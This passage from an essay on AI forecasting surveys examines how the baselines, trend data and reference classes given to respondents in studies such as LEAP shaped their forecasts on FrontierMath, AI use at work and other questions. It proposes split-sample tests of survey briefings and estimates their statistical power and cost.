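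The conditions of each test also need checking, because two testers can get quite different results from one model, as o3's two scores showed. Epoch AI's current rules let a model run Python code and use up to a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on each problem. A briefing should say whether the models behind the earlier scores had the same tools and token limit.

### Where the series starts

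With the uncorrected scores, extrapolation looks too timid. Moving the starting date changes that completely. When the AI Digest survey opened in late November 2024, the best FrontierMath score was 2%. Someone who drew a line from there to the 19% of April 2025, or from the 9% that o3-mini had scored in March, would have got these forecasts for the end of 2025:

| First score used | Straight line | Log-odds |
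|---|---|---|
| 2%, November 2024 | 51% | 96% |
| 9%, March 2025 | 104% | over 99% |

The outcome was 40.7%, so all four forecasts were too high. The closest was about 10 points too high, and LEAP's median expert was too low by the same amount. The log-odds method was far too low for 2026 but more than 50 points too high for 2025.

The period a trend covers affects how fast progress looks, partly because the best score on a benchmark jumps when companies release new models. Progress looks faster if the series ends just after a jump than if it ends just before the next one. A longer period smooths out the jumps, but it also includes years when progress may really have been slower.

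In 2025, it was unclear whether the faster pace of progress since 2024 would last, and Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the older trend and the faster one. Progress then stayed on the faster trend. One forecast put the best FrontierMath score at 32% at the end of 2026, but models passed that level a year early. Todd had stopped forecasting between the two trends by the end of 2025, and reports that later forecasts were more accurate.

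Forecasting growth between the long-run and recent trends was defensible at the time. Suppose a quantity has doubled every year over the long run but every six months recently. Over the next two years it will grow fourfold if the old trend returns and sixteenfold if the new one continues. A forecast of eightfold growth will be off by a factor of two either way, while a forecast based on the wrong trend will be off by a factor of four. Eightfold makes sense as a median, but someone who thinks the two trends equally likely should put the 25th percentile near fourfold and the 75th near sixteenfold. An organiser who shows data from only one period makes it harder for respondents to see that their range should be that wide.

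### The outside view

Some forecasting researchers would look beyond the series to how similar cases turned out, which Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) call the outside view. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, they argue that people tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. They call this the inside view and blame it for overoptimistic forecasts based on plans and scenarios.

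Their best-known example, which *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reprints, comes from a team that Kahneman joined in 1976 to write a curriculum on decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, Kahneman asked everyone to write down how many months they would need to finish a draft. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. One member, a curriculum expert, knew that similar teams had taken seven to ten years and that some had given up. The project took eight years.

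The expert had the relevant facts all along but, as Collins points out in *The outside view*, did not use them at first. The strongest argument for putting a reference class in a briefing is that forecasters may fail to apply even what they already know. Planners have since used reference classes for projects such as the Edinburgh Tram and London's Crossrail. In the simplest form of the method, they forecast that their own project will overrun by the average for similar projects.

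School curricula and tram lines have obvious reference classes, but AI progress fits several. The LEAP respondent who compared FrontierMath with an earlier benchmark, MATH, thought a score of 70% to 80% was plausible by 2028, well above the panel's median of 55% for the end of 2027. But FrontierMath tests expert-level mathematics, and no earlier benchmark closely resembled it. The companies that expect rapid gains on it are also selling a new technology, as were many companies that delivered little of what they promised.

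The cases people remember may also be unrepresentative. MATH comes to mind because models mastered it, and forecasters who choose benchmarks from memory are likely to leave out those on which progress stalled. An organiser could avoid this by first setting a selection rule, such as including every benchmark whose best score has ever been between 15% and 25%, and then looking up what happened on each one over the next three years.

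The term "outside view" can mislead. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* notes that people use it in several related senses, and that Kokotajlo proposed in 2021 to replace it with less ambiguous terms. Briefing writers can avoid this ambiguity by naming their past cases and explaining how they chose them.

Forecasters can use the same reference class and still disagree about what it shows. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also forecast faster gains on benchmarks such as FrontierMath. But someone could expect fast gains and still think human-level AI is far off, because they doubt that benchmarks measure progress toward it. Epoch AI sees disagreement over whether benchmarks measure such progress as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, two researchers with very different timelines.

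### How a superforecaster chose

In the Forecasting Research Institute interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a co-author of LEAP's research, explains how he answered two LEAP questions.

One forecasting question was about the share of US ride-hailing trips that self-driving cars would provide in 2027 and 2030, and the organisers supplied a baseline of 0.27%. Mayland first checked the calculation, then whether the organisers had measured the baseline the same way they would measure the outcome. The baseline covered only Waymo, which publishes good data, while the outcome would also depend on companies that might publish less.

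He then looked at how quickly earlier technologies had spread. They tended to follow an S-shaped curve, and he judged that self-driving cars were at the start of the steep part. But he based his numbers on the recent trend. Using a Goldman Sachs analysis and Waymo's figures, he assumed that the share would double every year and forecast 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030, which are almost exactly 0.27% doubled three and six times.

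The median expert said 7.3% for 2027, which is 0.27% tripled three times. A disagreement over whether growth is twofold or threefold a year led to a more than threefold gap within three years. Mayland thought he had given more weight to regulation and other physical barriers. He also did a pre-mortem, imagining that his forecast had failed and asking why. One answer was that an accident could lead to a regulatory backlash. Under his assumptions, one year without growth would halve the 2030 figure.

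The other question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven since the Clay Mathematics Institute announced them in 2000. At a steady rate of one solution every 25 years, the chance of another within five years is about 18%. Mayland rejected that rate because the problems are much older than the prize, about 100 years on average. Seven problems open for about 100 years each gives one solution per 700 problem-years. At that rate, the chance that at least one of the remaining six is solved within five years is about 4%.

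Mayland didn't know whether AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks were a useful reference class, because these problems need intense thought over very long periods. A statement by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, influenced his forecast most. Hassabis had said at the beginning of 2025 that the company might be a year and a half away from solving one of the problems, and Mayland had to decide how far to trust a chief executive on this. He gave 40% for 2030, twice the median of both the experts and the other superforecasters.

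According to Todd, AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, only a few months after the date Hassabis's remark implied, although the solution came from OpenAI. Mayland's 2% forecast for 2027 will probably still score well, because the question follows the Clay institute's rules, which require at least two years to pass after publication. For that date, reading the rules closely mattered more than any base rate.

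### Hype and changes of pace

Base rates are a good defence against hype. The XPT's experts expected machines to capture 60 times as much carbon dioxide in 2024 as they did, and seeing how slowly comparable technologies had spread might have lowered their forecast. Forecasters who hear confident claims from AI companies every week have good reason to want base rates too.

However, a base rate describes only the past pace of progress. Neither of the base rates for the Millennium problems could reflect the arrival of AI that does mathematics. One XPT participant tried to correct for this by using past forecasts as the reference class, citing the underestimates in the 2021 benchmark contest. That was good advice for AI, but the same upward adjustment would have made the carbon capture forecasts even worse.

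A forecaster can keep the base rate and still allow for a change. Mayland's slower rate implies a 4% chance of a solution within five years. If AI made solutions ten times as frequent, the chance would be about 35%. A forecaster who thought AI was equally likely to have this effect or none should answer about 20%, midway between the two, which happens to be close to LEAP's median.

The calculation helps locate a disagreement, because two forecasters can accept the same 4% and differ only on how likely a speed-up is and how large it would be. An organiser could supply the 4% and ask for the other two numbers. A tenfold speed-up turned out to be a cautious guess here, since Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

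## What a briefing for an AI forecasting survey should contain

Food-safety officials, engineers and ecologists have long asked panels of specialists to estimate numbers that no dataset contains, such as the chance that an imported pest will establish itself. Their protocols already cover what evidence to give panelists and when.

### What established protocols give experts, and when

Under the European Food Safety Authority's 2014 guidance on expert elicitation, organisers define the quantity, collect the evidence in a dossier and train the experts before anyone gives a number. They can then collect the judgements in one of three ways: the Sheffield framework (SHELF), by the statisticians Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan; a method devised by the mathematician Roger Cooke; or a Delphi survey, in which experts answer in rounds and see a summary of the group's answers in between. Ecologists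 often use a fourth protocol, IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate").

| Protocol | Evidence | Order of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| SHELF | Experts receive a dossier beforehand and review it together | Each expert privately gives plausible limits, then a median, then quartiles. The group discusses them and agrees on one distribution |
| IDEA | Experts receive background material and can do their own research | Each expert gives a lowest value, a highest value, a best estimate and their confidence in the range. They see one another's answers, discuss them and answer again in private |
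| Cooke's method | Organisers decide | Each expert separately gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile, including for test questions whose answers the organisers know. Experts who do well on those count for more |
| Delphi | Organisers decide | Experts answer, read a summary and answer again |

In SHELF and IDEA, experts give the extremes before the central estimate, as a precaution against anchoring. In all four protocols, experts answer on their own before seeing anyone else's number.

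LEAP's briefing for its question on how much US electricity AI will use gave an estimated baseline of 1.0% for 2024, but it also included other people's forecasts. One was an official projection that data centres would use 6.7% to 12% of US electricity by 2028, and another was Epoch AI's view that AI could reach about 10% by 2030. The official projection covers all data centres, while the question covered only servers specialised for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that "many forecasters anchor on institutional projections". One respondent converted the data-centre figures into an AI share, but anyone who skipped that step was comparing their answer with a larger quantity. The median expert forecast for 2030 was 7%. The projections may have improved that forecast, but they also made it less independent, so organisers should withhold such figures until respondents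 have answered once.

Under these protocols, experts don't normally give an estimate before they read the evidence. The organisers want the best final judgement and have little reason to measure how much the dossier changed it. To learn whether a briefing helps, the organisers of an AI survey have to add that step.

The protocols are also better suited to small panels. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) used a Delphi process to write a research agenda for AI forecasting. They invited 32 experts, of whom 15 answered the opening questions and 12 rated the resulting list, and four facilitators ran the process. At the same ratio, the 277 experts in LEAP's second survey would need about 74 facilitators, so a panel that large can follow the same order of steps but can't reproduce the discussion.

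### Two per cent of work hours

LEAP's third survey, in autumn 2025, shows that a baseline can be wrong even when organisers name their source. Respondents forecast the share of US work hours that involve generative AI. The briefing cited a June 2025 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that put the share between 1.3% and 5.4%. Just below, it gave a figure of 2.0% for September 2024 and described this as the average of the study's range, but the midpoint of that range is 3.35%.

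The survey gave respondents a baseline of 2.0% and a range of 1.3% to 5.4%, but the average of that range is 3.35%. Murphy and colleagues explain in a footnote that the 2.0% came from an earlier version of the study. The later revision put the midpoint at 4.1%. Under the survey's rules, if a future study reported a range, the average of that range would settle the question. The baseline therefore did not follow the rule for the outcome, which respondents could have discovered by averaging the range themselves.

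The median expert forecast 4% for the end of 2025, and Todd puts the outcome at 5.7%. The same forecast looks very different beside each possible baseline:

| Baseline | Change the forecast implies | Actual change | Share of actual change expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0%, the figure respondents saw | +2.0 points (doubling) | +3.7 points | 54% |
| 3.35%, midpoint of the range on the same page | +0.65 points | +2.35 points | 28% |
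| 4.1%, midpoint of the revised range | −0.1 points | +1.6 points | below zero |

In the bottom row, experts seem to have predicted that AI use at work would fall slightly, though few of them can have meant that. One respondent, who had clearly accepted the baseline, contrasted "current usage (2% of work hours)" with the nearly half of all tasks that AI might speed up, and expected explosive growth.

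The mistake also makes the long-range forecast hard to describe. The median expert expected 18% by 2030. Murphy and colleagues call this roughly four times the current level in their abstract and nine times in their detailed results, because one passage uses the new baseline and the other the old one. Fourfold growth by the end of 2030 is about 27% a year, and ninefold is about 42%.

The right baseline would have improved the 2025 forecast if experts were adding two points to the baseline, but worsened it if they were doubling it. Adding two points would have given 6.1%, only 0.4 points too high. Doubling would have given 8.2%, which is 2.5 points too high, compared with the 1.7-point miss they actually made. In that case, the bad baseline masked their overestimate of growth.

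Adding the question "What would you answer if the current figure turned out to be 4%?" would have shown which group was larger. Forecasters can answer conditional questions like this. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) had five groups forecast the US economy both overall and on the assumption of rapid AI progress. They found that experts disagreed mainly about the economic effects of very capable AI, and less about how soon it would arrive. Organisers need to ask such a question only when they doubt their baseline, as they should have here because the top of the study's range was four times the bottom.

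### How old was the FrontierMath figure?

The 19% baseline for FrontierMath dated from April 16, 2025. LEAP began in June, and the Forecasting Research Institute dates the first survey to "June/August 2025", so the figure was two to four months old when respondents read it. Murphy and colleagues say Gemini 2.5 reached 29% in August, after they had answered. By that account, 19% was still the record in Epoch AI's own tests throughout the survey.

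LEAP's baseline was lower than the 24% that OpenAI had announced for o3, which AI Digest had shown its own respondents. LEAP had a good reason to prefer the lower number, since Epoch AI's tests would settle the question. OpenAI's figure also came from a different set of problems. According to systems-analysis.ru, a reference site, OpenAI tested o3 on a version with 180 problems, whereas the collection had 300 by the end of February 2025. A line explaining why the 24% didn't count would have helped respondents who remembered it and wondered which number was wrong.

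The third survey has a clearer problem in a question that combined several benchmarks. A table described as current in September 2025 listed GPT-5's 24.8% as the best FrontierMath score, below the 29% that Murphy and colleagues date to August. Perhaps Epoch AI dates scores by the model's release and published the 29% later. A note above the table warned that some leaderboards might have changed, leaving respondents to check.

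Other LEAP baselines were much older. In the summer of 2025, respondents forecast the share of physics, materials science and medicine papers that would mention AI methods in their abstracts in 2030. The latest figures, from 2022, were 2% or 3%. Experts forecast about 30%, a tenfold rise in eight years. At a steady rate of growth, the share would already have been about 6.5% when they answered, and some respondents pointed out that it must have risen a lot since 2022. No newer figure was available because nobody had repeated the study, but the briefing could have said plainly that the number was three years old and probably too low.

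A baseline can also become outdated while a survey is open, as METR's time-horizon figure did three days before LEAP's eighth survey closed. LEAP lets respondents edit their answers for a short time, and its analysts use the final version. If organisers record the time of each answer, they can at least separate answers given before the news from those given after. Changing the briefing midway, as AI Digest did after o3, gives later respondents better information, but the survey's median then combines answers to two different questions.

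### A baseline with a date, a source and a margin

These cases all support starting a briefing with the baseline: its value, when it was measured and by whom, the version of the test, and the range of values the data allow. The organisers should calculate the baseline using the rule that will resolve the question. If they can't, they should say so.

A score's uncertainty range matters most when the test has few problems. Murphy and colleagues report Gemini's later FrontierMath score as 29%, plus or minus 3 points. By the same calculation, the margin on the 19% score would have been a little over 2 points, too small to change many forecasts. The best LiveCodeBench Pro score, however, was one problem out of 15, so the model's true success rate on such problems could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 32% (an exact 95% interval). The top of that interval is close to the median expert's forecast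 for the end of 2030, which was 33%. Respondents who saw the interval would have known that the score was almost no guide to how capable the models were.

Printing ranges may not help, because people with eight minutes per question may ignore them or treat the top and bottom as two more anchors. Nobody has tested this on AI forecasts. The background paragraph on the work-hours page gave the study's range, which extended above 4%, the median forecast for the end of 2025. Some respondents may have overlooked it because the baseline below it was a single figure, 2.0%. Printing the range beside the baseline would make it harder to miss.

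### The whole series, on a scale that respondents can read

A baseline by itself doesn't show respondents how fast scores are changing. Epoch AI attributed the median forecast's 20-point miss on Cybench, the hacking benchmark in the 2025 survey, partly to respondents who had not extended the existing trend. Organisers should show every measurement they have, print the values beside the chart and state whether the axis is linear or logarithmic. They should also mark any point where the test changed.

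Even a full series of past data leaves a lot of room for judgment. LEAP's respondents saw that global private investment in AI had reached about $130 billion in 2024. One of them calculated that continuing the series in a straight line would give $355 billion in 2030, and continuing it exponentially $997 billion. The median expert forecast $260 billion, below both. Some respondents thought AI investment was a bubble, and having the past data in front of them let them give that as a reason to depart from either line.

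The two extrapolations are best shown after a respondent's initial answer, along with the institutional projections. Showing them earlier would save respondents the arithmetic, which people do badly, but the extrapolations are also forecasts, and a respondent may settle on a number between them without thinking further.

A smaller problem is that LEAP's briefing on scientific papers charted the three fields on different vertical scales, though it warned respondents about this. Respondents who compared the heights without reading the axis labels could have thought the fields were at similar levels when they were not. A shared scale or a table of numbers would have made the warning unnecessary.

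### Several reference classes, or none

A briefing with only one set of past cases pushes all forecasters toward the same base rate, and the organisers may have chosen that set badly. With two or more sets, forecasters can at least see that there was a choice. LEAP's question on AI-discovered drugs is the best example, and its briefing was much more detailed than the one for FrontierMath.

Respondents forecast what share of sales of newly approved US drugs would come from drugs discovered with the help of AI that became available after 2022. The briefing said that previously approved drugs had taken an average of 10.5 years to get from the first phase of human trials to approval. It also said that AI-discovered molecules had succeeded in 80% to 90% of phase I trials, against about 40% to 65% historically, but that their phase II success rate of about 40% was no better than the historical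 rate.

If the 10.5-year figure held, a drug entering trials in 2023 would reach the market in 2033. The median expert still expected AI-discovered drugs to have 1.6% of these sales in 2027 and 5% in 2030, so the experts did not simply copy the base rate. Their explanations show where they disagreed. Those with low forecasts cited the ten-year wait and the ordinary phase II results, while those with high forecasts cited the phase I results and the chance of faster approval.

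This doesn't show that the past cases made anyone more accurate, since the earliest of these questions won't resolve until after 2027. The briefing was also long, and respondents had to read about approval counts, revenue curves, trial phases and recent AI systems before reaching a baseline of 0%. If organisers don't have time to find a second reference class and explain how they chose both, they should leave reference classes out, because a single convenient one is the most likely to mislead.

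### Two answers from each forecaster

Organisers could ask forecasters to estimate the current value and the value at the earliest forecast date before showing them any figures. Forecasters would then read the briefing and give their full answer. Comerford and Soll's experiments give some support for this, and the early estimates would show how much of each person's error came from a wrong view of the present.

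Suppose an expert says that 5% of work hours involve AI today and forecasts 7% for the end of the year. After reading that the current figure is 2%, the expert changes the forecast to 4%. The briefing lowered the starting figure but left the expected gain at two percentage points. If the outcome is 5.7%, the forecast was 1.3 points too high before the briefing and 1.7 points too low after it. An analyst who saw only the second forecast would conclude that this expert underestimates AI.

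But people's own first answers can anchor them too. Someone who has just typed 7% may move only partway toward a correct figure to avoid looking inconsistent. Organisers can measure this effect by having only a random half of the panel answer twice.

If accuracy prizes reward only the final answer, they give people no reason to think about the initial one. The organisers could announce that they will score one of the two, chosen at random after the survey closes.

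### A public record of what respondents saw

We know about the 2% error because Murphy and colleagues reprinted the question with footnotes on what had changed, and marked which notes respondents did not see. The same openness let critics compare LEAP's scenario question with the published result, and the institute changed its wording, as the comments under *Introducing LEAP* (2025) describe. Other surveys should do the same, since it takes no time from respondents.

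LEAP's record still has gaps. Its FrontierMath page linked to Epoch AI's live dashboard, so a respondent who clicked in June may have seen different scores from one who clicked in August. Archiving each linked page would fix that. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) labels its background text as written at the end of 2024, with a warning that details may have changed. The label is useful, but a dated list of changes would be better.

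The record should include definitions, because people can read the same one differently. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight experts and ten superforecasters about whether AI would speed up its own development threefold. They defined this as a two-year period before 2029 with as much relative growth in "effective compute" as the six years from 2018. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. Even so, some participants' explanations suggest they understood the terms differently. Most of the experts thought such a speed-up implied AI with general human-level ability, while the superforecasters were divided. Organisers can catch some of these differences for very little money by trying a briefing on a few people beforehand and having them explain the question in their own words.

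### When the benchmark changes

If FrontierMath is revised, LEAP's rule is to have the leading models tested on the April 2025 problems where possible. This works if the developers add new problems or replace sound ones, but works badly if they correct errors. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3. If all 128 had marked right answers as wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 57% on the old version. The real effect was surely smaller. But the median expert had forecast 75% by the end of 2030, and scoring the survey on the old problems could make that forecast look too high because of mistakes in the test.

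Switching to the corrected version has the opposite flaw, because the forecasters had started from 19% on the old one.

A better rule would have organisers rerun the model behind the baseline on the new version. If its score stays within the margin printed in the briefing, the question continues on the new version. Otherwise, the organisers close the old question, report it separately and ask a new one with a new baseline. This requires both the old problems and the old model to remain available. Epoch AI keeps the earlier version online with its dataset sizes, on pages such as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Organisers can't guarantee that the old model will remain available, so they should commission the rerun as soon as a revision appears.

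Benchmarks that change regularly need a different rule. LiveCodeBench Pro adds new sets of problems, and later sets may be harder. The Forecasting Research Institute says its question will resolve at 33% or higher because one model has already scored that on one quarter's set. A lucky result on an easy set therefore counts permanently. Averaging the best score on each of a year's four sets would be fairer, provided respondents read the rule before they answer.

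### A split-sample test that leaves everyone informed

Organisers can test a briefing by having some forecasters answer twice, before and after reading it. Giving the briefing to only half the panel would also test it, but organisers dislike this because half of their published forecasts would then come from people with less information.

For each question, a random half of the panel guesses before reading the briefing. These respondents see the question, the definitions and the resolution rules, then estimate the current value and give a median forecast for the nearest date. After that, they read the briefing and answer in full. The other half read the briefing before answering, as LEAP's respondents do now. Comparing the early guesses with the other half's forecasts for the same date measures the effect of the briefing. Comparing the two halves' final answers shows whether guessing first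 changes them.

Some people in the half asked to guess first will look the figure up. The survey platform pauses its timer when a respondent leaves the page, so organisers could record when people leave. They should still compare respondents by the version they received, because those who look things up probably differ from those who don't.

How small an effect could this detect? Let d be the difference between the two halves' average answers, divided by the standard deviation of the answers. For an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each half needs about

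n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16 / d²

people. The table applies this to the numbers who completed LEAP's second survey.

| Group | Respondents | In each half | Smallest detectable d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 277 | about 139 | 0.34 |
| Economists only | 60 | 30 | 0.73 |
| Superforecasters | 58 | 29 | 0.74 |
| Public | 1,022 | 511 | 0.18 |

The middle half of the experts' median FrontierMath forecasts for the end of 2025 ran from 27.3% to 37.5%. If the medians follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 7.6 points, so the test could detect a shift of about 2.6 points. Forecasts for the end of 2030 varied much more, so a shift would have to be 7.6 points to be detected. These figures are optimistic because people without a baseline will probably disagree more. If the early guesses had twice the spread, the detectable shift for 2025 would be about 4 points.

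Organisers will want to test several briefings at once, but dividing 277 experts among four versions would leave about 69 in each, enough to detect only differences of d = 0.48 or larger between versions. They could instead vary two features independently, such as whether the briefing includes a baseline and whether it includes past cases. Every expert would then contribute to both comparisons, with about 139 people on each side. This design would have little power to detect whether the effect of one feature depends on the other.

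There are too few superforecasters to detect anything but a large effect, so the change from each person's early guess to their final answer may be a more informative measure. Analysts should compare ranks or logarithms when answers differ by orders of magnitude, as they did in METR's pilot, so that a few extreme answers don't determine the result.

### Why accuracy takes longer

Adding respondents would do little to show which half of the respondents was more accurate. Both halves forecast the same outcome, so each question gives one comparison between two medians, however many people answer it.

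Nor are the questions independent. If the results for questions in the same survey have a correlation of ρ and there are m questions in each, then Q questions carry only as much information as

Q / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With six questions a month and a correlation of 0.3, a year's 72 questions are worth about 29. LEAP's organisers plan to continue for at least three years, which would give about 86. That is enough to detect a briefing that produces the better median on roughly 65% of questions, but probably not one that does so on 55%. And this assumes that every question resolves quickly, while many of LEAP's run to 2030 or 2040.

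Organisers could adapt Cooke's test questions by taking old benchmarks, removing their names, showing the scores up to some past date and asking respondents to forecast the next year. Dozens of questions would resolve at once because the answers already exist. This would work for comparing linear with logarithmic charts, or short series with long ones. It can't compare forecasts made with and without a baseline, because respondents who know neither a benchmark's name nor its scores have nothing to forecast from. Experts may also recognise a famous series, and all the outcomes would come from the same few years of AI progress.

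### What it costs

Experts in the guess-first half would spend perhaps two more minutes on each question, or 12 minutes on a survey of six. LEAP tells experts to expect 30 to 40 minutes, and the median is already 44. At the current rate of pay, the extra 12 minutes would cost about $45 a person, or $6,300 a survey for 139 experts. The added time is probably a bigger problem than the money, because the number of experts completing each survey fell over the first three. Organisers could restrict the test to two questions a month, which is enough to learn how the briefing changes answers. If the correlation is 0.3, learning about accuracy would then take about 56% longer, rather than three times as long, because questions in the same survey give overlapping information.

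If guessing first changes the final answers, the two halves of the panel can't be pooled, and the published median has to come from one of them. This raises the median's standard error by about 41%. For the 2025 FrontierMath forecast, the standard error would have risen from roughly 0.6 to 0.8 points, which is small compared with the forecast's error of nearly 10 points. The increase matters more for small groups. With 30 economists, the standard error is about 1.7 points, so comparisons between economists and computer scientists would become unreliable.

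Changing the briefing also makes old and new surveys hard to compare. When LEAP repeated its question about AI's effect on society after nine months, experts' average answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on the ten-level scale. If the organisers had also rewritten the background text, it would be unclear whether the 0.20 rise came from new opinions or new wording. Organisers can separate the two by giving a random half of the panel the old briefing for one round. The difference between the halves then measures the effect of the new text, and analysts can subtract it from the change since the last survey.
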